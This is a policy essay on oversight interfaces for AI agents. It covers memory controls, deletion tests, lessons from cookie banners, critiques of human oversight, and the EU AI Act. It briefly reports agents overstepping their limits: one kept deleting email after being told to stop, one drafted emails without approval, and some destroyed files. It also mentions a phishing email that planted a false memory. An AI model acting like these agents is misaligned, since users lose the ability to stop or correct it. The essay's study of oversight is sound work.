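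Some agents read their memory regardless of the task. Claude Code loads up to 200 lines of its own notes at the start of every session. Anthropic also offers developers a memory tool that automatically adds an instruction for the model to check its memory folder before doing anything else.

### Gumbo, a memory built from screenshots

The idea of letting people correct such records is older than language models. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judy Kay worked on "scrutable" user models, which let people inspect and correct what a program had recorded about them. Most user models have been narrow, covering someone's taste in music, for example, or their use of a single program. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a much broader one. Their assistant, Gumbo, builds it from screenshots of whatever the user does on their computer:

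1. A filter blocks observations that the user probably wouldn't want recorded, such as a bank password.
2. A model turns the rest into statements about the user, each with its reasoning and a confidence score. A wedding invitation might produce "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0, and a statement that the user needs a suit with 0.4.
3. The software retrieves earlier statements on the same subject. It multiplies each one's relevance by exp(−2 × decay × age in days), so a statement with a decay of 0.1 keeps about 25% of its relevance after a week.
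4. The model revises the old statements in light of the new ones.

When an agent revises its memory, it can become more confident than the evidence justifies. In one of the paper's examples, Gumbo has recorded that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then records that the user sent a recipe to a colleague during a meeting. From these two observations, it revises the entry to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises its confidence from 6 to 10 out of 10.

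On Gumbo's Memory page, users can view, add, edit and delete statements. A thumbs-down on a suggestion has less effect, because the software treats it as one more observation for the model to interpret. Even a deletion might not last, since Gumbo could infer the same thing again from the next day's screenshots.

In the first evaluation, 18 people each built a model from their last 200 emails. They judged 76% of the full system's statements accurate. Two simpler versions scored about the same, although participants preferred the full system's statements in direct comparisons. In the second evaluation, five people used Gumbo for five days and judged 79% of a sample of statements accurate.

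The researchers also call the confidence scores well calibrated, meaning the scores match how often the statements are true. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. A system that gave every statement a confidence of 50% would score 0.25. Gumbo's method scored 0.17 in the email study but 0.28 in the five-person study, mostly because it was underconfident. If a product asked users to check only the low-confidence entries, many of those entries would be correct.

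Neither evaluation tested whether people could find errors on the Memory page or whether their edits took effect. The five Gumbo users knew the authors directly or through an acquaintance, and one said they would never have installed the tool otherwise.

Some participants disliked statements that were accurate. Gumbo recorded that one person was unhappy with their job, and another wanted to hide statements about their abilities even if those statements were true. People therefore need to be able to delete correct entries as well as wrong ones. Outside content can also corrupt a memory. In the first study, a phishing email produced a statement about an interest the participant didn't have.

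### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had used their legal right to a copy of their data and donated it. ChatGPT had saved entries for 65 of them, an average of about 32 each.

Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. The researchers attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT's own initiative. They may have missed some requests, because they searched for trigger words and list only English examples, although 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), another analysis of ChatGPT memories, searches for such requests in several languages and allows for typing errors. Still, missed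 requests are unlikely to explain most of the 96%.

About 28% of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained data that the law specially protects, such as health information. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of participants, even though OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. These figures are rough because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time on a sample.

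The study also reports that 52% of entries contained psychological information, a category that includes preferences and goals. These appeared in 73% of those entries, so the information was usually not very intimate, but some entries were, such as a note that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

Dash and colleagues conclude that most memories are faithful, with 84% directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure measures how much of an entry's wording appears somewhere in the user's history, which is weak evidence that the entry is true. They also had GPT-4o rate how well the user's messages supported each entry:

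| Support in the user's messages | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

The last two rows add up to about three doubtful entries per person. Some may be correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess with little at stake, but it relies on the same reasoning as guessing that someone who wants a vegetarian menu is vegetarian.

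The analysis doesn't show whether participants knew about these entries, and other evidence on this is thin. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research in which users often misunderstood what deleting data accomplishes. In *Semantic Commit* (2025), a study of how people update AI memory, four participants in a group of eight added, edited or deleted entries. Two of Gumbo's five users sometimes forgot that it was recording them. The list of statements reminded people that it was still active, so a memory page may be useful even to someone who doesn't change anything on it.

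### Controls in four products

The table compares the memory controls in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Claude Code, as described in the companies' documentation. The Claude details come from Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and the Gemini details come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Some controls depend on the user's plan or region.

| Can the user… | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Claude Code |
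|---|---|---|---|---|
| View entries? | Yes, in a summary that may omit details or a list of saved memories | Yes, in a list of topics | Yes, in a summary | Yes, as text files |
| Correct them? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete them? | Yes, but past chats and other sources need separate deletion | Yes, one at a time or all at once | Yes, but past chats need separate deletion | Yes |
| Add to them? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
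| Switch memory off? | Yes; past chats remain | Yes, by pausing or erasing it | Yes | Yes, for the model's own notes |
| Trace an entry to its source? | Partly, through "Sources" shown under a response | Partly, through links to past chats that Claude cites | No such control described | No such control described; the screen shows when the model reads or writes memory |

The biggest gap is in tracing memories to their sources. *Always-On Agents* reaches a similar conclusion about deployed assistants, whose public controls usually only let users edit or disable memory and rarely show where derived entries came from. A user who finds "User is vegetarian" can't delete the chat behind it without knowing which chat that was.

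Claude Code users can open the same files that the model reads, whereas ChatGPT users see a high-level summary of what the model may use. A fact missing from that summary may still affect a response. The documentation supports changing Claude Code's provisional rating for editable memory from "partial" to "present", if a test confirms that the files hold everything the agent remembers.

ChatGPT and Gemini users can also ask what the assistant remembers. This is convenient, but the answer may be incomplete. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to five separate memory systems and asked it what each one held on particular topics. Its answers scored an average of 66% to 84% for complete and accurate reporting, depending on the memory system. The study didn't test ChatGPT's or Gemini's memory, but it is a good reason to provide a list of memories as well.

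### A deletion that fails

Consider what might happen when the user with the vegetarian friend tries to correct the mistake in ChatGPT:

1. In March, the user asks for the dinner menu, and ChatGPT saves "User is vegetarian".
2. In June, the user notices the odd restaurant suggestions, finds the saved memory and deletes it.
3. The March chat is still in the user's history, and ChatGPT can still refer to past chats.
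4. In July, the user asks for another restaurant. ChatGPT finds the March chat, draws the same conclusion and leaves out the steakhouse.

To remove information from ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI tells people to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove it from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. This is more than the delete button seems to require. Switching memory off and on again isn't a substitute, because ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. The option "Don't mention this again" makes future references less likely but leaves the source in place.

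In Claude, deleting a conversation leaves the memory entries that came from it. In an older version that some Enterprise customers still have, deleting a conversation also removes it from the memory summary. Someone who learned the older version's behaviour could easily leave entries behind without realising it. In Gemini, the effect of deleting an email from a connected Gmail account may not appear for days.

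A fact can also survive deletion in a form that the user wouldn't recognise. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deletion must remain meaningful after a system has turned the content into a skill or absorbed it into a model's parameters. An agent might save a procedure for booking lunches that includes the step "filter for vegetarian", and a search of its memory for entries about the user might miss that step.

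An agent might wrongly infer that a user is vegetarian from a March chat about a dinner menu, then choose restaurants accordingly. Deleting the chat would fix this, but the user would lose the menu. A lasting correction such as "Not vegetarian; the March dinner was for a friend" would be better, because it could stop the agent from making the same inference again. A correction wouldn't work for a private fact, since the system would have to store the fact in order to avoid it. Products therefore need both lasting corrections and deletion that removes every copy.

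### What "editable" should mean

A text box and a delete button aren't enough to make a memory editable. The failed deletion suggests five conditions:

- The user can see everything that may affect the agent's work, including inferences and the past chats it uses.
- A correction also updates any conclusions that depended on the old information.
- A deletion removes every copy, or the screen lists the copies that remain and how to remove them.
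- The change applies from the next task, in every product that shares the memory.
- The old information doesn't return when the agent rereads a source that the user kept.

Goel and colleagues provide a good model for testing whether an agent changes and forgets facts on request. In each of 100 scenarios, they gave an agent a chain of related facts, then asked it to change one and forget another. They asked the same questions before and after these requests, and counted a success only if the agent had known the fact beforehand. Otherwise, a system that never stored anything would pass the forgetting test. After a change, the agent had to give only the updated answer to questions that depended on the changed fact.

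The researchers' own prototype erased 47% of the facts, another system erased 19%, and the other three erased none. No system made more than six of the 164 edits successfully. Some of the zeros reflect how the test was set up. For example, one system can delete records by ID number, but the researchers' connection to it didn't use that function. The figures therefore don't show how often deletion fails in ChatGPT or Claude, but they show that an agent can accept a request to forget something and still use it.

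A tester could adapt the method to a finished product:

1. In a new account, mention in an ordinary conversation that the user always flies from Newark.
2. In ten new sessions, ask for a flight to Chicago without naming a departure airport. Count how often the agent searches from Newark.
3. Delete the fact with the control that an ordinary user would find first.
4. Repeat the ten sessions immediately, after any delay that the company mentions, and after switching memory off and on. Include any other products that share the memory.
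5. Make the same request from an account that has never mentioned Newark.

The last step shows how often the agent would choose Newark anyway. If it searched from Newark nine times before the deletion, once afterwards and once in the comparison account, the deletion probably worked. If it still searched from Newark five times after the deletion, the fact probably survived somewhere. To test a correction, the tester would change Newark to Philadelphia and check that the agent searches only from Philadelphia. A later request for airport parking would show whether related information had also changed.

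The tester should look at the flight search itself because an agent could stop mentioning Newark but still search for flights from there. This test can't show whether the company has erased the data. The prototype in *HEAMS* hides deleted entries from its searches but keeps them in a log, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

### Finding the controls and keeping memory accurate

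Feng and colleagues argue that memory controls should be easy to find, and warn that developers could discourage people from using them by hiding them deep in a settings menu. They suggest regulating the number of clicks needed to reach them. That would prevent the worst cases, but people who don't suspect an entry is wrong have no reason to open the controls, even when they are as easy to reach as ChatGPT's, which take three selections (Settings, Personalization, Memory).

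Showing a memory entry when it affects a task would help more. ChatGPT's Sources partly do this, but they appear below a finished response. An agent that makes bookings should list the entry among the assumptions in its plan, for example as "Searching vegetarian restaurants, based on a saved memory", with a link to correct it.

Even when the controls are easy to reach, users still have to review what the agent remembers. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated or conflicting rules, because the model may choose arbitrarily when two rules conflict. A programmer may do this for an important project, but few people will regularly reread 32 entries about their own lives, and a system like Gumbo produces new ones all day.

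Users could reduce this work by excluding some subjects in advance. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion. Users who choose to let Claude save them see a notice each time it does. Goel and colleagues added a filter to their prototype that applied rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information." With the filter, the prototype could later recall at most 16% of the prohibited facts, compared with up to 100% without it. But it also lost 16% of the allowed facts, so users would sometimes have to repeat themselves.

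A clarifying question can also correct the agent's memory. Before booking a lunch for twelve colleagues, the agent could ask whether the restaurant has to be vegetarian, then replace its guess with the answer. One Gumbo participant suggested something similar for low-confidence statements.

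## Deciding which patterns the law should require

A cap on the number of clicks needed to reach memory controls is one of many rules that a legislature could write for agents. Most patterns in the catalogue suit at least some products, but a law covers every product, costs money to enforce and changes slowly. A pattern therefore needs more in its favour to become a legal duty than to become a good design choice. Five questions help to decide:

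- Does the pattern address a real harm? An agent that keeps deleting email after its user has told it to stop is a clear example.
- Is there evidence that it changes outcomes? This means fewer errors or less damage. A feeling of control isn't enough, because it didn't track results in Yan's experiment.
- Would firms supply it anyway? If they would, a law adds little except protection against a later change of mind.
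- Can an outsider check it? A regulator needs a test to run or a right to see the company's records.
- Can a company meet the requirement in form while failing in substance? A stop button that closes the window and leaves the task running would do so.

The questions about outcomes and substance are easy to confuse. A stop button may work perfectly but change nothing because nobody presses it in time, or people may press it promptly and the agent may keep running.

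### Starting with the features that firms leave out

Feng and colleagues recommend that policymakers start with the patterns that firms have the least commercial reason to build, learn from the regulation of dark patterns, and prepare evaluators to check compliance. As an example of the first recommendation, they would regulate the display of the sandbox's condition before the display of an agent's reasoning, because many developers already show the reasoning but few tell users whether the sandbox is still containing the agent.

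That reasoning deals only with supply. A feature may be missing because the company doesn't pay for the harm its absence causes, but also because it's of little use or because nobody knows how to build it. The sandbox display has the last problem, because it isn't clear what the display should measure. If a law required one now, many companies would probably add a green light based on whatever was easiest to measure.

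A better sign of undersupply is that the people who would benefit can't reward the company for providing the feature. A user whose files are wrecked by an agent can switch to another product, but a supplier whose invoices the agent sends to the wrong person can't, because the supplier isn't the company's customer. Buyers also can't choose a product for something they can't see, such as whether its stop button also stops sub-agents. And some useful features may be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like an interface less when it reduces their overreliance.

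Feng and colleagues would also regulate features that firms already supply, because developers might remove them for convenience, under market pressure or after A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a product and keeps the version that scores better. If the score is the number of tasks completed, a version with fewer interruptions will tend to win, even if some of the removed interruptions would have prevented damage. The worry is plausible, but the customer who couldn't find a takeover control in ChatGPT Work is only one anecdote supporting it.

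In a better-documented case, however, Anthropic replaced approval prompts with automated review as the default for most Claude Code users. Automated review had blocked far more dangerous commands than approval prompts in the company's own test. If a 2025 law had required approval prompts by default, it would have kept the weaker safeguard in place. A rule against removing a control should therefore let a company replace it with something that works at least as well, provided the company publishes the test that shows this.

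### Unsubscribe links and cookie banners

Feng and colleagues cite the one-click unsubscribe button in marketing email as a precedent for regulating interfaces by law. The example shows that governments will regulate an interface, but it does not show that such laws work, because they give no figures on compliance or on how much unwanted email the button has prevented.

The unsubscribe button is at least easy to regulate, because the user wants one simple thing and can ask for it with one click. An inspector can test the button by subscribing with a new address, clicking it and seeing whether more email arrives. Few agent controls are this simple, though a stop button comes close.

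Researchers have studied cookie banners much more closely, with less encouraging results. Cookies are small files websites store in a visitor's browser, and many track people from site to site. EU law requires consent for cookies that a site doesn't strictly need. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required that this consent be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Many sites buy their consent pop-ups from specialist suppliers.

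Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected 680 consent pop-ups by five leading suppliers from the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK in September 2019. They checked three minimum conditions: the visitor had to take a clear action to consent, refusing everything could take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 80 sites (11.8%) met all three, and half of the 680 had no "reject all" button. Full compliance was probably even rarer, because the researchers checked only what their software could measure.

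A follow-up experiment tested how much the design mattered by using a browser extension to show 40 people different consent pop-ups during their normal browsing. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. All the participants lived in the United States and most were students, so the effect may differ in other groups.

In the same experiment, users never went beyond the pop-up's first page in about 93% of interactions, and they consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. A right to detailed agent settings on a third screen would probably help very few people.

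Later studies checked whether refusing cookies has any effect. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites an analysis of 97,000 EU websites. Singh, Jin and Kim surveyed 14,000 sites in 2025 and found 838 banners in their EU sample, as they report in *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026).

| Sample | What the researchers found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 680 UK sites, 2019 | "Reject all" took no more clicks than "accept all" | 12.6% |
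| EU sites with a reject option, from the 97,000 | The site still set analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal | 65.4% |
| 838 EU banners, 2025 | Refusing took more clicks than accepting, or the banner offered no way to refuse | 62% |
| 838 EU banners, 2025 | The site set cookies after a refusal | 23% |
| 838 EU banners, 2025 | The software found no way to withdraw consent later | 43% |

The drop from 65.4% to 23% isn't evidence of progress, because the higher figure covers only sites that offered a way to refuse, the lower one covers every banner, and the two studies counted cookies differently. Singh and colleagues also report that banners with only an "accept" button have disappeared, and suggest that fines are the reason. But they also found no banners that hide the refusal option behind "more options", which is hard to reconcile with the many banners that require extra clicks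 to refuse. Their survey therefore can't show that the fines worked.

Even with these problems, the studies show that a site can display the required button without doing what the button promises. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), one cause is that websites send visitors' data to advertising companies as usual, attach a note that the visitor has refused, and rely on the recipients to discard the data. A stop button that only asks sub-agents to stop has the same weakness. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly distinguishes a review that records a rejection from a gate that can prevent the action. The law should require controls that, like the gate, can prevent the action.

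Outsiders can check cookie banners at scale with automated tools such as the one in *Cookiescanner* (2023). *Cookiescanner* also mentions that Google was fined €150 million over a refusal option that appeared only after an extra click. Regulators may be able to reach many sites through a few suppliers of banner software. Of the 80 sites that met Nouwens and colleagues' conditions, 73 used Quantcast. But nearly three-quarters of Quantcast's customers still failed, so good software isn't enough if customers can configure it badly. The same applies to a company that buys an agent and changes its settings.

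Feng and colleagues want technical, legal and design experts to work together on agent rules and to test their effects on users, in case a rule backfires. France has done something like this for cookies. *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) tested six banner designs on 3,947 people to meet the needs of the French data protection authority, where one of the researchers worked. *Okay, whatever* (Habib, Li and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 1,109 people, favoured a notice that blocks the page until the visitor chooses, together with a permanent button for changing that choice.

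Both studies appeared years after the GDPR took effect. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), research on dark patterns in consent notices influenced a later law, the Digital Services Act, but didn't lead to reform of the GDPR itself. Lawmakers would do better to run such experiments before writing a rule for agents, and to set a date for reviewing it afterwards.

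The cookie evidence most strongly supports Feng and colleagues' suggestion that government bodies such as the UK's AISI, and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, should test whether a pattern is present and works as expected. These organisations already examine agents before release. They would also have to test them again after release, because Michael and Roesner found Claude creating email drafts without the required approval in a product already in use.

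### How much to ask of the user

A more basic objection is that a law requiring human oversight may protect companies better than it protects people. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies, mostly laws and official guidance, on software that helps officials make decisions, such as by scoring how likely a defendant is to be arrested again.

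Twenty of these policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, a restriction an agency can get around by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none sets a standard for it.

Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. They accept wrong recommendations, reject correct ones, and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with an explanation. The policies also give agencies a reason to feel safe with poor software and someone to blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green thinks more of the responsibility lay with those who had chosen and supplied a system with a known record of errors.

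Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with the machine as a sign of real oversight. Green objects that people often make decisions worse when they overrule an algorithm. A minimum refusal rate for approval prompts would have the same flaw. If three of every 100 requests were harmful and the law required users to refuse ten, even a perfect reviewer would have to refuse seven harmless ones.

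Green would require an agency to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and to give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. Public approval seems reasonable for an agent that decides welfare claims, but requiring it for every consumer agent would be impractical. The burden of proof is easier to apply to consumer agents. A company that relies on approval prompts for safety should have to show that people refuse dangerous requests.

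The rest of Green's argument concerns human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a decision, so it applies most to approval prompts and watch mode, which depend on that judgement. It applies less to a sandbox, which limits damage even if the user is asleep. People can also learn from some of an agent's mistakes, such as a wrong flight booking, whereas a judge who detains someone never finds out what that person would have done if released.

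Passi and Singh similarly warn that users of agents can become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely. They propose dividing the work of oversight between builders, who make agents, and deployers, the organisations that put them to use.

Builders would let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They would also provide clear controls for limiting the agent, and choose what to display based on the task and the user's expertise. Before adopting an agent, deployers would secure access to its logs and the right to an independent review. They would also decide who may halt it or revoke its credentials, and give those people the time and training to do so.

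Duties on deployers fill a gap that an interface rule would leave. An office worker with an excellent stop button may still not press it if they expect only to get in trouble for missing a deadline. But a person who uses an agent at home has no deployer, so any legal protection for them has to come mainly from duties on the builder.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage may build up, because supervising agents wears down the attention and expertise that supervision requires. Passi co-wrote both works, so they aren't independent support for each other. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, it will count a tired user's quick "yes" as a success, and the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

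Research on older kinds of automation supports the concern about attention. The evidence on lost skills, however, comes largely from personal accounts and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis.

Many of their remedies are for employers rather than interface designers to carry out, including rotating staff, having people regularly do the work without AI, and keeping approval decisions away from anyone who would benefit from approval. They also suggest measuring how carefully people review, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. A law that required such measurements should forbid that use.

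Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that better tools will solve the problem by arguing that such tools are necessary but not sufficient. That conclusion also seems right for interface rules. These arguments count heavily against a rule that only gives someone the chance to click "allow", but much less against a rule that requires an existing control to work as described.

### Whether it is too early to prescribe patterns

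In February 2026, Anthropic argued that it was "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". In its data, experienced Claude Code users approved fewer individual actions and interrupted more often. It said that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Such a rule would also change complex work most, because among developers who build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic said regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

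Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in rules that leave it free to design them. Its evidence on changing habits also comes mostly from programmers. Even so, the later evidence on approval fatigue supports its example.

However, requiring approval for every action is probably the worst possible interface rule, so the example doesn't justify such a broad conclusion. A stop control causes no friction until someone needs it, and new findings about users' habits are unlikely to make a broken one acceptable. A regulator also can't test whether a person is "in a position to intervene" without deciding what to look for, such as whether any action starts after the user presses stop. The law can require that no action does, and let the company decide what the button looks like and where it goes.

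### Scoring the six patterns

The table scores each pattern from 0 to 2 on the five questions, and a higher score is a stronger reason for a legal requirement. Under "undersupplied", 2 means firms are unlikely to provide the pattern without a law. Under "hard to fake", 0 means a product could pass a reasonable test and still fail its users, 1 means a good test would expose a fake, and 2 means the pattern would be nearly impossible to fake. Every score is a judgement, though the reasons for it draw on evidence.

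| Pattern | Real harm | Changes outcomes | Undersupplied | Checkable | Hard to fake | Total | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Most products show a trace; a better layout didn't help people catch more errors; stated reasoning may be unfaithful |
| Control transfer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Some agents have no documented stop; an inspector can press the button and see what happens; people may still press it too late |
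| Watch mode | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Few agents have it; supervision gave mixed results; a user can be present without paying attention |
| Rules | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Most products offer them; users' own rules blocked less overreach than approving each action; tests can reveal a rule that doesn't work |
| Editable memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Editing is common but tracing an entry to its source is not; nobody has shown that people find the errors |
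| Sandbox with health display | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Confinement limits damage; nobody has tested the display, and it could miss a leak |

Control transfer ranks first, and would still rank first if any single score changed by one point. The order of the other five means little. Adding up the scores also treats the questions as equally important, but a legislator might reasonably reject any pattern that scores 0 for outcomes.

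Feng and colleagues' advice would instead put the sandbox display ahead of features that firms already provide. They are probably right that firms won't build the display unprompted, but a stop control is much easier to define and test.

Several patterns have lower totals because the catalogue combines a part that would make a good legal requirement with one that wouldn't. For example, an action log that the agent can't edit would be a better requirement than displayed reasoning, because an inspector can compare the log with what the agent did in a test. The log would also help settle disputes such as the one over the unwanted shirt. The law could let companies decide whether to offer a "never" setting but require any such setting to work. It could also require that a fact deleted from the agent's memory stop affecting later tasks.

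The useful part of the sandbox pattern is the confinement. If the sandbox can't start, the agent should stop and ask. Claude Code's default in that case is to run commands without it. An inspector can test whether an agent stops by disabling a component the sandbox needs.

Undo is not one of the six patterns, although Feng and colleagues mention rollback under control transfer. It would probably score about as well as a stop control, because agents have permanently destroyed people's files, current undo features miss many changes, and an inspector can test it by comparing a folder before the agent's work with the same folder after the undo. The law would have to limit the requirement to actions that software can reverse, which excludes sending an email.

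The law should not require watch mode until there is better evidence that it helps people stop harmful actions. Researchers could plant a harmful action on a sensitive page and compare how many people stop it with watch mode on and with it off. If the numbers were about the same, requiring watch mode would mainly give companies a record that the user had been present.

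## Writing a legal requirement and testing whether a product meets it

A stop control is the strongest candidate for a legal requirement. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, already requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". But most agents that people use at home or in an office aren't high-risk, and no company has to comply before December 2027. The Act also doesn't specify what has to stop, how quickly, or how an inspector would check.

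### What the AI Act requires for oversight and logs

The oversight rules are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online text that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article explicitly mentions interface tools. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

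- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, or overreliance on the output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

This largely overlaps with Passi and Singh's four conditions of effective oversight and has the same weakness: it sets almost no thresholds. The only number in the article is in the rule that at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a public place, before anyone acts on it. Police and border agencies can be exempt from this rule.

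The duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning meets the duty by keeping people "aware" of the bias, but research on older automation found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

The phrase "safe state" would be much more useful if the article spelled out what it means. For an agent clearing a mailbox, a sensible reading is that the agent starts nothing further and the user can see what it has finished.

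The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies and regulators can identify risks and monitor them in use. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months; deployers have the same duty.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match. It doesn't specify whether other logs must include what an approval prompt showed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over delegation and oversight. This seems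 right for approvals. If an agent sends an auditor confidential invoice rows, the log entry "approved by user" doesn't show whether the prompt mentioned those rows.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. These duties partly address the worry that employees will be blamed for a system they had no power to stop. But they are easy to meet on paper, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as evidence. It recommends naming the reviewer, defining what should trigger an intervention, and recording what happens when the system misbehaves.

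### Which agents are high-risk, and from when

An agent's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, regardless of how much it does without supervision. It may be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. Otherwise, it must be intended for one of the particular uses listed under the areas in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

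| Agent | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Books flights or clears a mailbox for its owner | No | Neither use is in Annex III |
| Writes and tests ordinary software | No | The same |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Employment |
| Assesses welfare claims for a public authority | Yes | Essential services |
| General office agent that an employer sets up to rank applicants | Yes | The employer has given it a high-risk purpose |

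Summer Yue's agent, which kept deleting email after she told it to stop, would be in the first row. The EU's legal requirement for a stop control therefore doesn't cover the best-known case of a user being unable to stop an agent.

The office agent in the last row is an awkward case because an employer that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider, with all a provider's duties, even though it can't rebuild the agent's stop control. The original provider normally has to help with documents and technical access. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, restates an exception for a provider that has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could be enough to qualify for the exception, and the employer would then have a duty it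 lacks the means to fulfil.

A company can't easily avoid the rules by splitting its agent into parts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would have companies assess a multi-agent system from end to end, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

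The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, gives the new dates:

| System | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
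| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A company could therefore launch an applicant-ranking agent in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers without a stop control, provided its design didn't change significantly. Agents change so often that this exemption may not last long in practice. But the amending law doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model, probably the most important change to an agent, counts as significant.

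### Rights over an agent's memory

The GDPR already applies to most consumer agents, whatever their level of risk. Three of its rights are relevant when an agent wrongly saves "User is vegetarian" after the user asks for a dinner menu.

The right of access in Article 15 entitles the user to a copy of their personal data. This should include inferences about the user as well as facts the user stated. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, so personal data can include an opinion about someone.

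Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and to complete a record by adding a statement. A user could use it to add a lasting correction such as "Not vegetarian; the March dinner was for a friend". The record that the user asked for a vegetarian menu is accurate and can stay.

Under Article 17, users have the right to have their data erased on certain grounds, for instance when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The right has exceptions, such as data the company needs for a legal claim.

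These rights don't guarantee that users can edit the agent's memory themselves, though. A company generally has a month to respond to a request and can take two more months if the request is complex. The agent might keep booking vegetarian lunches in the meantime. The company can also handle requests by email instead of providing a control in the product. An interface rule could add that a correction must take effect from the next task. An inspector could check this by counting the agent's choices before and after the edit, as in the test with flights from Newark.

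### Rules in Singapore, the United States and China

Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework from IMDA recommends that companies decide in advance which actions need human approval, such as irreversible ones, and check regularly whether human oversight is still effective. The second recommendation goes beyond what Article 14 explicitly requires, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty under the framework.

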